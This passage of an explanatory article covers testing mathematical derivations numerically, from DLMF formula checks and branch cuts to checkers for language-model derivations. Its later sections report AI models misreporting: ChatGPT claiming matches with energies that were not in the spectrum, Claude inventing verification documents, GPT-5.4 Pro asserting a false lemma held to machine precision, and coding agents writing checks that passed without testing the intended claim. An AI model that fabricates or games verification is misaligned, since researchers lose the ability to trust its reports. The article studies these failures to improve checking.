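- The other 15 cases included one duplicate, which left 14 different equations. For 12 of these, the program had used forbidden values because the constraint appeared only in the surrounding text.
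- The last two exposed a bug in Mathematica.

None of the 94 failures came from a false formula. A program that labels undefined results "not evaluable" would have reported only 15 false alarms, or 1.2 percent. The false-alarm rate is probably higher for harder formulas, since the equations Mathematica can simplify tend to be easy.

Even a low rate of false alarms matters when errors are rare. Suppose a test flags 1.2 percent of true lines and every false one. If 50 lines out of 1,000 are false, it flags those 50 and about 11 true lines, so a flagged line is probably false. If only one line is false, it flags that line and about 12 true ones, so a flagged line is probably true.

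### The real errors

Some of the failures were real errors. In an earlier, smaller test with Maple, described in *Automated Symbolic and Numerical Testing of DLMF Formulae using Computer Algebra Systems*, Cohl, Greiner-Petter and Schubotz (2018) translated 2,405 of 4,078 formulas and confirmed 660 symbolically. They tried the rest at −½, ½ and 3/2, along with special values for some constraints, and 418 passed while 892 failed.

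One of the 892 was a formula for a Ferrers function, a relative of the Legendre functions, with an erroneous minus sign. The same mistake was in the printed handbook from 2010, and the library corrected it in 2017. The program also found a missing comma in the constraint that 2ν must not equal "−1, −2 −3, ...". Without the comma, "−2 −3" is a subtraction, so the constraint literally excludes −5 instead of −2 and −3.

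The 2022 test found no further errors as serious as the wrong sign. Most of the newly found problems in the library were in the information attached to formulas. In one group of formulas, for example, two locally defined quantities had been mislabelled as Legendre functions since 2010.

The tests also found errors in the software. For one integral, Mathematica correctly returned a residual of 0 when three of the variables were the exact fraction 3/2, but crashed when they were the decimal 1.5. The developers traced this bug to a version from 2016 and fixed it in 2020. Symbolic simplification can also give a wrong verdict. Maple 2016 simplified the nth derivative of e^(z²)erfc(z) to zero, although its value is 1 when n = 0 and z = 0.

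### Branch cuts

Every nonzero complex number has infinitely many logarithms, which differ by multiples of 2πi because e^(2πi) = 1. Software normally returns the one whose imaginary part is above −π and no higher than π. The computed logarithm therefore jumps by 2πi when its input crosses the negative real axis, which is called the branch cut.

The rule log(ab) = log a + log b is true for all positive a and b. But suppose a and b are both e^(2πi/3), one of the ten values in the DLMF test:

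- log a + log b = 2πi/3 + 2πi/3 = 4πi/3
- ab = e^(4πi/3), which is the same number as e^(−2πi/3), so log(ab) = −2πi/3

The residual is exactly −2πi, with a magnitude of about 6.28. If a and b each take all ten values, the rule fails for 25 of the 100 pairs, and a single failure is enough to reject it. *The Exponential World* (2021) states the rule only up to multiples of 2πi, which makes it true for all nonzero complex numbers. A mathematician who writes "log" may mean it in that looser sense, but comparing two numbers doesn't reveal which sense was meant.

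Square roots cause the same problem. *Understanding Branch Cuts of Expressions* (England, Bradford and colleagues, 2013) gives the example √a√b = √(ab). At a = b = −1, the left side is i × i = −1 and the right side is 1.

This can happen with real numbers too. According to *Branch Cuts in Maple 17* (England, Cheb-Terrab and colleagues, 2013), the formula 2 arcsin z = arcsin(2z√(1−z²)) holds only in an hourglass-shaped region of the complex plane. On the real axis, this region ends at about ±0.707, so at z = 0.9 the two sides differ: the left is 2.240 and the right is 0.902.

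Two programs can also return different values for the same function. Greiner-Petter and colleagues report that arccot(−½) is about 2.03 in Maple and −1.11 in Mathematica. The values differ by π, and both follow legitimate conventions. If a model derived a line under one convention, a checker that uses the other may reject it.

In most physics derivations, the simplest way to avoid these false alarms is to sample only physically possible values, which usually keeps the quantities inside logarithms and roots positive. When a derivation does use complex numbers, the values on either side of a branch cut need separate tests, because an identity may hold on one side and fail on the other.

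A test can easily miss such a region. Kahan's teardrop, a formula from fluid mechanics, holds everywhere in the complex plane except in a teardrop of area about 1.3 around part of the negative real axis. All ten values from the DLMF test lie outside the teardrop, so the formula would pass. Even 100 random points from a square of side 20 centred on zero would all miss the teardrop 72 percent of the time.

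England, Bradford and colleagues describe a more reliable approach. Their software calculates the branch cuts of a formula, which divide the plane into regions. Within each region the formula is either true throughout or false throughout, so testing one point per region is enough to show where the formula holds.

### Assumptions in the surrounding text

The line cos(nπ) = (−1)ⁿ is true for every whole number n, but a derivation may state that condition only once, several paragraphs earlier. A program that reads only the equations and tries n = ½ gets 0 on the left and i on the right, so it rejects a true line. The 12 equations in the control test failed for this kind of reason. FunGrim largely avoids the problem by storing each formula's assumptions with it.

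A definition can go missing in the same way. The DLMF's chapter on Airy functions defines ζ = ⅔z^(3/2) and uses ζ in later formulas, such as Ai(z) = √(z/3)K(ζ)/π, where Ai is the Airy function and K is the Bessel function of order ⅓. At z = 1, ζ should be ⅔, and both sides equal 0.135. But if a program treats ζ as a free variable and sets it to 3/2, the right side is 0.040. Cohl and colleagues mention this definition as a typical source of failures in the 2018 test.

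A program can base some assumptions on mathematical conventions. For instance, the 2022 program treated n, m and k as whole numbers. It also applied each function's constraints to every formula containing that function, which increased the number of correct evaluations but occasionally caused errors. The DLMF defines the gamma function for arguments with a positive real part, and the program applied that constraint to a formula for |Γ(iy)| with real y. Since iy has a real part of zero, the constraint ruled out every value of y.

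Filtering a fixed list of values can also leave nothing to test. For example, no whole number or fraction greater than 1 satisfies the constraint 0 < x < 1. Cohl and colleagues therefore wrote rules that match common constraints to suitable values, such as x = ½ here.

### Translations that make a test meaningless

The DLMF tests say much less about false passes, because nobody knows which of the formulas that passed are false. Greiner-Petter and colleagues did find one formula that passed for the wrong reason. It defines the second derivative as the derivative of the first:

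d²f/dx² = d/dx(df/dx)

The formula doesn't show that f depends on x, so the program translated f as an ordinary variable. The derivative of f with respect to x was then zero, and the test compared 0 with 0. The formula is true, but with the same translation the test would also have passed d²f/dx² = 7 df/dx, which is false for most functions.

Deliberately introducing an error into the line can reveal a meaningless test. If d²f/dx² = d/dx(df/dx) still passes with its sign flipped, as d²f/dx² = −d/dx(df/dx), the test isn't measuring anything. This check takes one extra calculation and is especially worthwhile for lines with derivatives or functions whose arguments are implicit.

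### Equations that are almost true

Some false equations pass the test because their two sides are extremely close. The best-known examples are integrals studied by David and Jonathan Borwein, which use the function sinc(t) = sin(t)/t. The integral of sinc(t) from 0 to infinity is π/2, and it stays π/2 when the integrand is multiplied by sinc(t/3), then also by sinc(t/5), and so on up to sinc(t/13). Multiplying by sinc(t/15) as well lowers the integral to about 0.499999999992646π, which is 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ below π/2 (Schmid, 2014, *Two curious integrals and a graphic proof*).

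*When random walkers help solving intriguing integrals* (Majumdar and Trizac, 2019) explains the break with a crowd of people who all start at zero on a line. Each person first moves to a random position between −1 and 1, so the crowd is spread evenly over that range. Each then takes a random step of at most 1/3 to the left or right, then one of at most 1/5, and so on. The integral is proportional to the density of the crowd at zero. This density can change only when the maximum lengths of the later steps add up to more than 1, the distance from the edge of the crowd to its centre. The sum 1/3 + 1/5 + ... + 1/13 is 0.955, and adding 1/15 brings it to 1.022.

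A test with a threshold of 0.001 would accept π/2 however many factors the integral contained, because the value never falls more than about 0.0000352 below π/2 (Cook, 2024, *The Borwein integrals*). Even the relative tolerance of 10⁻⁹ suggested earlier would accept the first false case.

Other examples have errors far too small for ordinary precision to detect. *Sinc integrals and tiny numbers* (Bäsel and Baillie, 2015) studies a similar integral, whose integrand starts as 3 sinc(3t) and is then multiplied by sinc(t), sinc(t/3) and so on. The integral stays at π/2 for the first 56 of these factors, and the 57th lowers it by about 4 parts in 10¹⁴³.

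Borwein integrals are unlikely to appear in a physics derivation, but replacing a sum with an integral is routine. Calkin and Gallagher (2024) discuss a case where this gives π correct to more than 42 billion digits, even though the equation is false. In a much simpler example, replacing the sum of ½e^(−n²/4) over all integers n with an integral gives √π, with a relative error of only 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷, too small for double precision to detect. If a model writes "=" instead of "≈" here, a 16-digit check will pass the false step, but a 30-digit check will catch it.

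Agreement to 30 digits doesn't always mean that an equation is exact. Borwein and Borwein (1992), in *Strange Series and High Precision Fraud*, present twelve equations involving series. Five are exact, and the other seven are correct to at least 30 digits, one of them to more than a billion. Bradshaw and Vignat (2023), in *Dubious Identities*, add five more puzzles of this kind, some of which are also near-identities.

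These examples are rare and were chosen because they are surprising. A lost factor of 2 or a wrong sign usually changes a value by far more than any tolerance. The more likely problem is a good approximation that the derivation presents as exact. This may be harmless in a numerical result, but it matters if a later line subtracts the main term and keeps only the difference.

### Investigating a failed line

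Cohl and colleagues list four possible reasons for a failure: invalid sample values, a wrong translation, an error in the formula and an error in the software. Only an error in the formula means the derivation is wrong, so the other three are worth ruling out first, starting with the quickest to check.

**Some results should be rechecked at another sample point.** If the output is infinity or "Indeterminate", the test gives no verdict. An ordinary number can also be misleading. For one DLMF formula with a Bessel function, Mathematica returned a residual of 0.398942 at x = ν = 1.5, although the formula is true. One term in its calculation divides infinity by infinity at ν = 3/2. The term's limit there is −0.398942, so leaving it out produces that residual. Whole numbers and simple fractions often hit such special points, which is another reason to prefer values such as 1.37.

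**Comparing the points that fail with those that pass can help explain a failure.** In the 2022 test, roughly 690 of the 1,784 failed formulas held for at least one set of values. If a line holds for positive numbers but fails for negative or complex ones, the likely cause is an unstated assumption or a branch cut. A residual of ±2πi after a logarithm, or a change of sign after a square root, also suggests a branch cut. A line that fails at every point may still be true, because a missing definition, such as the one for ζ, can make a true line fail everywhere.

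It helps to compare the translated code with the original line and with the text before it, which may define a symbol or restrict its values. A lost bracket is easier to see if the program prints its code back as a formula. Translating the line a second time without looking at the first version can reveal a misread symbol.

**Repeating the calculation in another way can help catch a wrong verdict.** Using more digits will show whether rounding is the cause. Bäsel and Baillie calculated the sums behind their tiny differences to 60 decimals and then to 70, and the results agreed. At ordinary machine precision, the difference for one integral had been wrong in every digit and in the exponent. Integrals can also be checked by integrating numerically instead of using a formula produced by the system. When Greiner-Petter and colleagues set Mathematica to ignore conditions on its results, its formula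 for the integral of e^(−t)/t from z to infinity included a false ln z term. Direct numerical integration avoids that kind of mistake. A second program can also help if both programs use the same branch cuts.

Line 4 of the oscillator derivation still fails after all of these checks, so the remaining explanation is that the line is false. It has no logarithms or roots, the test values x = 0.1, 1 and 4 are all allowed, and calculating with more digits doesn't change the residual.

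The person checking can also be too quick to blame the software. Schmid recounts that a researcher who checked the Borwein integrals with a computer algebra package saw the pattern break at sinc(t/15) and concluded that the package had a bug, although its result was correct.

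## Does it catch errors in what language models write?

A carefully edited reference work contains few errors, so most of its lines that fail a test are true. Text from a language model usually contains more errors, but its equations are scattered through prose and often leave out their assumptions. Elimelech and colleagues ran their checker on such text and published the results in November 2026. The checker raised the accuracy of three small models by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points.

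### Interrupting the model at a false equation

The checker reads the model's output as it arrives. After each new piece of text, it uses regular expressions (patterns that match text by its form) to find mathematical expressions the model has just finished. It splits chained equalities into pairs, then filters out definitions and equations with different symbols on the two sides, as described earlier. It also skips claims too short to mean anything and claims it has already tested, since models often repeat a line.

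SymPy then evaluates both sides of each remaining equation, once if the equation contains only numbers and otherwise at several sampled values. This takes a few hundredths of a second on an ordinary processor, while the model keeps writing.

If the verdict is "fails", the program stops the model and deletes everything after the false line, but keeps the line itself. It then adds a short message, written as if the model had noticed the problem. The message calls the line incorrect, gives the value of each side and ends with "Let me redo that step." The model continues from there. For the oscillator, the message about line 4 would give the values 1.08198 and 0.76894 but wouldn't mention a sign, so the model would have to find the cause itself. The program interrupts at most three times per problem.

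### ASyMOB and its comparison rule

The test used 2,700 easy and intermediate problems from ASyMOB. Shalyt and colleagues built this collection from 100 university-level problems on integrals, differential equations, series, limits and hypergeometric functions. They expanded these to 35,368 problems by adding symbols, inserting large numbers or multiplying terms by complicated expressions equal to 1. One original problem is to find the limit of (2 tan(x/2)/x)^(3/x²) as x approaches 0, which is e^(1/4). A version with three extra symbols has the answer A·e^(C/4). On average, the models they tested solved 74.6 percent of the original problems and 46.8 percent of the full collection.

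To grade an answer, they give every symbol a random value and evaluate the model's expression and the correct one. The two results must differ by less than 0.002 percent five times in a row. Elimelech and colleagues use the same procedure to compare the two sides of a line. At x = 1, lines 3 and 4 of the oscillator derivation differ by 29 percent, so line 4 fails. The difference drops below 0.002 percent only when x is above about 6.1, so line 4 would pass only if all five random values of x were that large.

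Indefinite integrals need an exception because they are defined only up to a constant. For example, sin²x and −cos²x are both correct integrals of 2 sin x cos x, and they always differ by 1. The grading rule therefore accepts two such integrals if their difference is the same all five times. Extending this exception to other lines would be a mistake, because if a model dropped the ½ from line 3, the residual would be 0.5 at every x and the false line would pass.

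ASyMOB also contains true equalities that symbolic simplification fails to confirm. Shalyt and colleagues used five types of expression equal to 1, each in an easy and a hard form, and SymPy failed to simplify two of the five hard forms to 1.

### Finding an error and repairing it

Each model attempted every problem five times without the checker and five times with it:

| Model | Correct without checks | Correct with checks | Problems right in all five runs | Answers interrupted |
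|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 796, then 958 | 53.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 428, then 451 | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 254, then 255 | 21.8% |

The number of wrong answers fell by 14.9 percent for Qwen3-30B but only 1.8 percent for Qwen3-4B. The models wrote 6 to 7 percent more tokens, mostly because they redid steps. The deletions removed fewer than 16 tokens per answer on average, so the interruptions came soon after the false lines.

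Checking helps correct a wrong answer only if the checker finds a false line and the model then repairs the derivation. To measure how often the checker finds one, Elimelech and colleagues ran it on the finished answers from the runs without interruptions. It found a false equation in 22 to 72 percent of the wrong answers, depending on the model. With interruptions, 21 to 51 percent of those flagged answers ended up correct.

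The second figure probably overstates the benefit, because some of the answers would have come out right on another attempt anyway. Without checks, Qwen3-30B got 62.4 percent of its answers right but solved only 29 percent of the problems in all five runs. Comparing the accuracy of all flagged answers with and without interruptions is a better measure, because it also counts any correct answers that an interruption made wrong. That accuracy was higher with interruptions by 10.2 percentage points for Qwen3-30B, 6.4 for Gemma and 6.0 for Qwen3-4B.

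Accuracy on answers without a flag stayed the same, within statistical error, as expected, because the program adds nothing unless a check fails. Some of these answers were still wrong. The error may have been in a sentence, in an equation that the filters removed, or in a formula that SymPy could not evaluate. For Qwen3-4B, the checker flagged about 22 percent of all answers, although 77 percent were wrong. So at least seven in ten of the model's wrong answers contained no false equation that the checker could detect.

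A flag doesn't necessarily mean that the final answer is wrong. The checker flagged more than half of Qwen3-30B's answers, although only 37.6 percent were wrong. Even if it caught 72 percent of the wrong ones, the highest rate for any model, those would make up only 27 percent of all answers. At least half of the flagged answers must therefore have been correct. In some of them, the model may have corrected the error later or made it in a passage that didn't affect the result. Other flags may have been false alarms caused by assumptions stated only in the problem.

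The experiment also does not show how much the content of the message matters, because it had no comparison group in which the program interrupted at random lines or left out the two values. Part of the gain could come from prompting the model to redo some of its work.

The checker helped most with problems that a model could already solve some of the time. It locates errors but does not supply a method that the model lacks. For Qwen3-30B, Elimelech and colleagues grouped the problems by how often the model had solved them in four runs without checks, then measured the effect on the remaining run. Problems with one to three successes improved by 8.4 to 8.8 percentage points and accounted for about 82 percent of the total gain.

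Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Reason, Reward, Refine*, found a similar limit when they trained small models on physics problems. During training, a separate verifier identified the first error in each solution and gave the model feedback on it. In the best cases, calculation errors fell from 56.9 to 23.5 percent, but conceptual errors fell only from 89.7 to 68.7 percent.

### What small models and symbolic problems leave untested

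The three models in the experiment have between 4 and 30 billion parameters and are far weaker than the best current systems. Stronger models make fewer errors, so a checker has fewer to find. They may also benefit less from outside calculation. When Shalyt and colleagues let GPT-4o run code, its score on the full collection rose from 16.8 to 35.3 percent. But o4-mini, a stronger model, fell from 78.1 to 76.1 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 78.5 to 69.5 percent. These results are not directly comparable with the checker's, because the models wrote the code themselves.

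Substitution can reveal only some of the errors that strong models still make. In the quantum field theory test in *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, strong models sometimes calculated a different quantity from the one in the question. Every equation in such an answer can be true. If a model is asked for the oscillator's heat capacity but correctly derives its mean energy instead, every line will pass the numerical check.

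ASyMOB problems also leave out much of what makes a physics derivation difficult. Each one provides the formula and any assumptions, and the model has to find an integral, a limit or a similar result. It doesn't have to turn a description into equations, choose an approximation or identify which physical law applies. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about wrong premises, which a later section covers.

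### Running a script for each step of a physics solution

*Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible checker, tried on TPBench, a set of 57 theoretical physics problems ranging from undergraduate to research level. A language model divides a solution into numbered steps and writes a SymPy script for each calculation. It runs the scripts, compares their output with the solution and gives the whole solution a score of 0 or 1.

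Gao and colleagues used the step verifier to choose the best of 50 attempts at the same problem. A program first grouped attempts whose final formulas gave the same values at five test inputs, and kept one from each group. The step verifier then graded each remaining attempt ten times, and they chose the one with the highest average grade. If several tied, the model compared them in pairs. They also tried a majority vote and a simpler method in which the model judged each solution by reading it, without scripts. In every case, the same model wrote and judged the solutions.

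The table shows how many problems each method got right. The last column combines the results of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o4-mini-high on the 25 problems in the two hardest levels.

| Method | Gemini 2.5 Pro, hardest level (of 11) | Three models, two hardest levels (of 75) |
|---|---|---|
| Judging by reading | 3 | 25 |
| Majority vote | 4 | 34 |
| Step verifier with scripts | 6 | 39 |
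| Perfect choice among the 50 attempts | 7 | 50 |

This comes closest to a direct comparison between reading and calculating, since both methods judged the same attempts. The verifier with scripts did clearly better, but the samples are small. On the hardest level, its lead over the majority vote for Gemini 2.5 Pro is two problems. Gao and colleagues point out that part of the improvement comes from going through the solution one step at a time, and they did not measure this separately from the effect of the scripts.

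On average, the verifier divided a solution into 8.2 steps and wrote a script for 83 percent of them. It could check algebra with polynomials and fractions of polynomials, standard derivatives and integrals, and residues, which are used to evaluate complex integrals. It could only partly check approximations and limits, and it could not check advanced path integrals or the general tensor calculations needed in general relativity.

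Gao and colleagues mention comparing the verifier with manual grading but give no figures for how often the two agreed. They report that the verifier sometimes penalised correct but advanced steps because it couldn't verify them. A checker with a separate "not evaluable" verdict would avoid that mistake.

One of their examples, a problem about clumps of dark matter, shows both the strength and the weakness of the method. The solution requires the average of a quantity X over part of a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Its values for this integral and a similar one with X² were both too large by a factor of σ. The verifier found both errors and recognised that the later algebra was consistent with the wrong integrals, much as line 5 of the oscillator derivation follows correctly from line 4. A numerical test would have revealed both errors at any positive value of σ except 1.

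The verifier then approved the last step, although the solution's formula is wrong there too. The solution replaces erfc(−y) with 1 + erfc(y), when it should be 1 + erf(y). The verifier's own script uses erf, but the model still judged that the result matched the solution. If σ and the other parameter, b, are both 1, the formula gives 0.777 before this step and 0.731 after it. A program that compared these two numbers would have rejected the step.

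In a second example, Gao and colleagues show the verifier checking the imaginary part of an integral about particle production in an expanding universe. The solution gave it as −√(k²−m²a²)/H. The script contains −(ma/H)√(k²/(m²a²)−1), which is the same formula in another form, but the output shown with the script has an extra a in the denominator. The verifier rejected the solution's line because it lacked that a. At k = 3, m = 1, a = 2 and H = 1, the solution's formula gives −2.236 and the verifier's correction gives −1.118. Evaluating the integral directly gives 1.571, so both formulas are wrong.

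The same solution also includes a step whose "script" contained only reasoning in comments and no calculation. The 83 percent figure is therefore an upper limit on the share of steps the verifier tested by computation. These failures were in how the model wrote the scripts and interpreted their output, so a fixed program should do the comparison wherever possible.

### Testing a claim on special cases

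*Solver Agent* (Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno, 2026) describes a system for long calculations in string theory. The system records every assumption, calculation and result, along with the earlier entries each one uses. The main model can send an important step to a separate verifier, which sees only that step and the entries it depends on. The verifier restates the claim, checks whether those entries support it and, where possible, derives it another way. It can also test the claim symbolically or numerically on special cases and at the boundaries of its range.

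If the verifier rejects a step, it gives a reason and any counterexample it found. The main model must then add a correction and redo any work that relied on the rejected step. The old version stays in the record. Before the researcher sees the answer, another verifier reviews the whole record and recalculates some of the key quantities.

A special case is useful when its answer is known independently of the derivation. The oscillator has two such cases, absolute zero and very high temperature. Line 4 is correct at absolute zero, so only the high-temperature case exposes the error. At x = 0.01, line 4 gives xu = 0.010, but the value should be close to 1. Also testing an ordinary value such as x = 1.37 makes the check less likely to miss an error.

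The system checks an individual step only if the main model classifies it as pivotal. A dropped minus sign in a routine rearrangement might not qualify, and then only the final review could catch it. Morgensztern and colleagues used the system to prove a theorem and work through several examples, but they don't report how many errors the step verifier caught or missed.

### Looking for the error by reading

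The usual alternative to calculation, asking a model where a solution first goes wrong, worked poorly in 2025. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave GPT-4o flawed solutions, each about 13 steps long, to advanced school mathematics problems. GPT-4o identified the first false step in 39 percent of them, and in 44 percent when it also had a correct solution to compare with. Choosing a step at random would have been right about 10 percent of the time.

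A correct solution often takes a different route, so its lines don't match those of the flawed one. Srivatsa and colleagues therefore had the models first rewrite the flawed solution with as few changes as possible, using the correct solution as a guide. This raised GPT-4o's score to 49 percent. They also found that success at solving a problem was only weakly related to success at finding an error in someone else's solution.

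Stronger models did better on harder material. *Hard2Verify* measured how well 29 models and scoring systems could find the first error in solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent olympiad problems. Experts spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in these solutions. The main score averages the share of flawed solutions in which a model finds the first error and the share of correct solutions it accepts. GPT-5 scored 70.6 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.5 percent.

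A model can score near 50 percent by approving almost everything. Llama 3.3 70B scored 49.4 percent, but only 2.5 on a second score that penalises imbalance between the success rates on sound and flawed solutions. The two scores imply that the model passed about 98 percent of the sound solutions and found the first error in only about 1 percent of the flawed ones. The researchers found that weak models generally marked nearly every step as correct.

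*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared four smaller open models with two leading ones on proofs that people had graded. The smaller models were at most about 10 percent less accurate, but up to 25 percent less consistent when they judged the same proof again. With specialised prompts, Qwen3.5-35B performed as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro. A numerical test always gives the same verdict if the equation, sample points and precision are the same.

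These results aren't directly comparable with the 22 to 72 percent from Elimelech and colleagues. Their checker only had to find one false equation anywhere in a wrong answer, which is easier than naming the first false step. But it could not check prose, and many steps in an olympiad proof are arguments with no equation to evaluate. Of the two methods, only reading works on those steps. Calculation has a clear advantage on lines that a program can evaluate, particularly when a valid step looks unusual, as in the linear equations of Mazdarani and Toxtli.

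### Sign errors

A wrong sign is easy to miss when reading but usually causes a large numerical difference. *LinAlg-Bench* (Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq, 2026) had ten models do matrix calculations without tools and classified all 1,156 wrong answers by their first error. Sign errors were the most common type for 3×3 matrices, at 33.0 percent, but made up only 17.2 percent for 5×5 matrices. The weakest group of models made 221 of the 270 sign errors, and Gemini 3.0 Pro made none.

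The same researchers then studied sign errors in detail in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026). In one example, Qwen-2.5-72B calculated the determinant of a 4×4 matrix, which is found by adding and subtracting products of the matrix's entries. The model wrote one minus where there should have been a plus and got 323 instead of 83, although the rest of its arithmetic was correct. The wrong sign changed the answer by 240, twice the size of the affected term, so that term must have contributed 120 instead of −120.

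Among sign errors collected from five open models, a wrong minus was about twice as common as a wrong plus (1,037 cases against 491). Changing a model's internal activity could reverse many of these errors. In Llama 3.3 70B, it corrected 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in integration by parts, but it also turned correct minus signs into errors. In Phi-4, it had almost no effect. A numerical check needs only the text, so it works the same way for every model.

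However, the check has to test the right equation. In the determinant example, the false line expands the determinant into separate terms. The lines after it agree with each other, so a program has to calculate the determinant from the original matrix and compare it with the expansion. If it treats "det(A)" as a name and skips that line as a definition, it will find nothing wrong.

Integration by parts needs similar care. The integral of xe^x from 0 to 1 is e − (e − 1) = 1, but writing a plus instead of the first minus gives 4.437. Evaluating the original integral numerically reveals the mistake. Checking only the arithmetic after the wrong sign would miss it, because that arithmetic can be correct.

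Under ASyMOB's rule, a wrong sign on a term in a sum can go undetected only if the term is smaller than about 1/100,000 of the total at all five sample points, which is rare unless the term is a tiny correction.

In *LinAlg-Bench*, the main problem with larger matrices was that models stopped calculating and made up an answer. This was especially common for eigenvalues, the values of λ for which det(A − λI) = 0, where I is the identity matrix. The eigenvalues of a matrix must add up to its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, and 9 of 20 invented answers passed that test.

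Substituting each proposed eigenvalue into the equation det(A − λI) = 0 is a stronger check than comparing their sum with the trace. The matrix A with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has eigenvalues 1 and 3, which add up to its trace of 4. The incorrect values 0.5 and 3.5 also add up to 4, but at λ = 0.5 the determinant is 1.25 instead of 0.

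## Can the model that wrote the derivation also run the checks?

Language models can write and run code, so the easiest way to check a derivation is to ask the model that wrote it. The arithmetic is usually reliable, because an ordinary program does it. But the model still chooses which equation to test, and it also reports the outcome. Two physics projects from 2026 had problems with one or both of these steps.

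### Invented energies

Pozsgay and Vona tested their spin chains with exact diagonalization. A chain of 12 spins, each up or down, has 2¹² = 4,096 configurations. The chain's Hamiltonian, which describes how the spins interact, can be written as a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix whose eigenvalues are the chain's possible energies. A standard routine computes these from the Hamiltonian alone, so a mistake in the derivation can't affect the results. The number of rows doubles with each added spin, which limits the method to short chains.

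ChatGPT's solutions predict the same energies by treating each down spin as a particle, with equations for the particles' momenta and a formula for the energy. In the first of the three models, with the coupling constant set to 0.6, one particle with momentum p has energy 4.8 cos p − 4 sin 2p. On a ring of 12 spins, p must be a multiple of π/6. The formula gives 4.8 at p = 0 and −1.0641 at p = π/3, and both numbers should be among the eigenvalues. With more particles, the momenta depend on each other, so a program has to solve for them numerically.

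A match shows only that the predicted energy is somewhere in the list. If the sine term in this formula had the wrong sign, the one-particle energies would all still match, because −p is allowed whenever p is, so both signs give the same 12 numbers. States with several particles are a stronger test, and Pozsgay and Vona included states with up to four. They also give the energies to between six and ten decimal places. With fewer decimals, a wrong value could easily match one of the 4,096 numbers by chance.

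At first, they let ChatGPT make the comparison. It wrote Python scripts, ran them and reported the results. Sometimes it reported energies that were not in the spectrum, but only when the derivation contained a mistake that the actual numbers would have exposed. This could happen even after the model had written and run correct scripts, so reading the code would not have revealed the problem.

Pozsgay and Vona don't say how often this occurred, but the pattern makes the model's report of a check nearly worthless as evidence. If the model claims agreement whether the derivation is correct or not, its report can't help tell the two cases apart. Claude likewise invented verification documents in Schwartz's project.

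After these incidents, Pozsgay and Vona ran the diagonalization in a separate program every time. When they showed ChatGPT the real mismatches, it could usually correct the derivation. In some runs, for example, it had extended equations for two particles to any number of particles without checking that this was valid. Given the mismatch, it switched to the more complicated method that the problem required, without being told which one to use.

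ChatGPT still wrote much of the code for the published comparison. It worked in isolated sessions without access to the Hamiltonian when it wrote the programs that solve for the momenta, so it could not calculate the true energies and adjust its answers to match. The physicists and the model each wrote part of the diagonalization code, which they cross-checked on shorter chains.

Even an independent comparison of energies checks only the end of the derivation. It could not have revealed ChatGPT's mistakes in intermediate formulas when the final ones were correct, so the two physicists also checked the derivations.

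### A lemma that held "to machine precision"

Akhmerov asked for numerical checks from the start. Besides the expansion for short junctions, his project concerned a Josephson junction's energy at small phase differences φ. This energy is approximately c₂φ² + c₄φ⁴, and he and his colleagues had conjectured that the ratio α = 12c₄/c₂ always lies between −1 and 0. In February 2026, he wrote an instruction file for a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs. In it, he told the agent to look for proofs, try several approaches in parallel, validate each step numerically and keep a log.

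GPT-5.4 proved the lower bound in March. Akhmerov then asked GPT-5.4 Pro to prove the upper bound. Its first answer relied on a lemma (an intermediate claim) and included the statement that the lemma held numerically to machine precision, meaning that any discrepancy was no larger than rounding error. When he asked whether the lemma was true, the same model gave an explicit counterexample.

It is unclear from his account whether the model tested the lemma only at points where it happened to hold or never tested it properly at all. Either way, the model produced the counterexample when asked a direct question, but not when told to validate. This is a single incident, but asking a model to look for values that break a line takes little effort.

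The upper bound turned out to be false too. The conjecture was based on numerical calculations with random junction models, none of which had violated it. About a dozen attempts at a proof failed in March. In April, Akhmerov asked GPT-5.4 Pro again, and it found a violation by searching numerically through a structured family of junctions. Within a day, a coding agent confirmed the result in three ways, including by fitting the energy directly.

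A smaller counterexample, with only four sites, is easy to check. For this junction, α depends on a function of frequency:

T(ω) = 4(ω² − 9)² / (ω⁴ + 14ω² + 18)²

Let M₁ be the integral of T from zero to infinity, and M₂ the integral of T² over the same range. Akhmerov's formulas give α = −1 + 3M₂/(2M₁), so α ≤ 0 requires M₂/M₁ to be at most 0.6667. Here the ratio is 0.6709, which makes α about 0.0063. Anyone can compute the two integrals without trusting the model that found the example. The violation is very small, which may help explain why random sampling missed it.

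### Checks that miss the point

Akhmerov's agents repeatedly wrote checks that passed without testing the intended statement. One agent was supposed to compare the theory with Kwant, a program for simulating electron flow, but it used Kwant only to diagonalize a finite matrix and never solved the scattering problem that made the comparison worthwhile. Agents also assumed the claim they were meant to prove, and made sign errors in symmetry conditions.

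The same thing could easily happen with the oscillator. Suppose a model has to test line 4, u = ½ + 1/(e^x+1), and its script compares the right sides of lines 4 and 5. Both are 0.76894 at x = 1, so the script prints a residual of zero. The number is genuine, but it only shows that the step from line 4 to line 5 is valid. To test line 4, the script has to compare it with line 3 or with the sums in line 1.

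Akhmerov tried to solve the problem with better tools, starting with ones that recalculated every number in the paper from code. He then added SymPy checks of individual steps, as a compromise between rigour and effort. The agents building these checks kept finding ways to satisfy them without doing what they were for. In one case, the code that printed an equation already contained the derivation that the check was supposed to establish.

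In August, he asked an agent to try formalizing the results in Lean, and within days Lean had replaced the SymPy checks, mainly because SymPy tested isolated pieces of algebra, whereas Lean checks a complete statement together with its assumptions. An agent can't pass by proving something easier unless it changes the statement, and that change is visible. The paper's numbered equations are printed directly from the statements that Lean checked, and the build fails if an equation has no such statement.

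Lean still leaves some work for people. The printing program is ordinary Python code that Lean does not check, and it could show two different quantities with the same symbol. An audit therefore records whether quantities that share a symbol are equal or distinct. Readers also have to decide whether the listed assumptions describe the junction they care about, and only people or models review the text between the equations.

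### Repairing claims under an exact verifier

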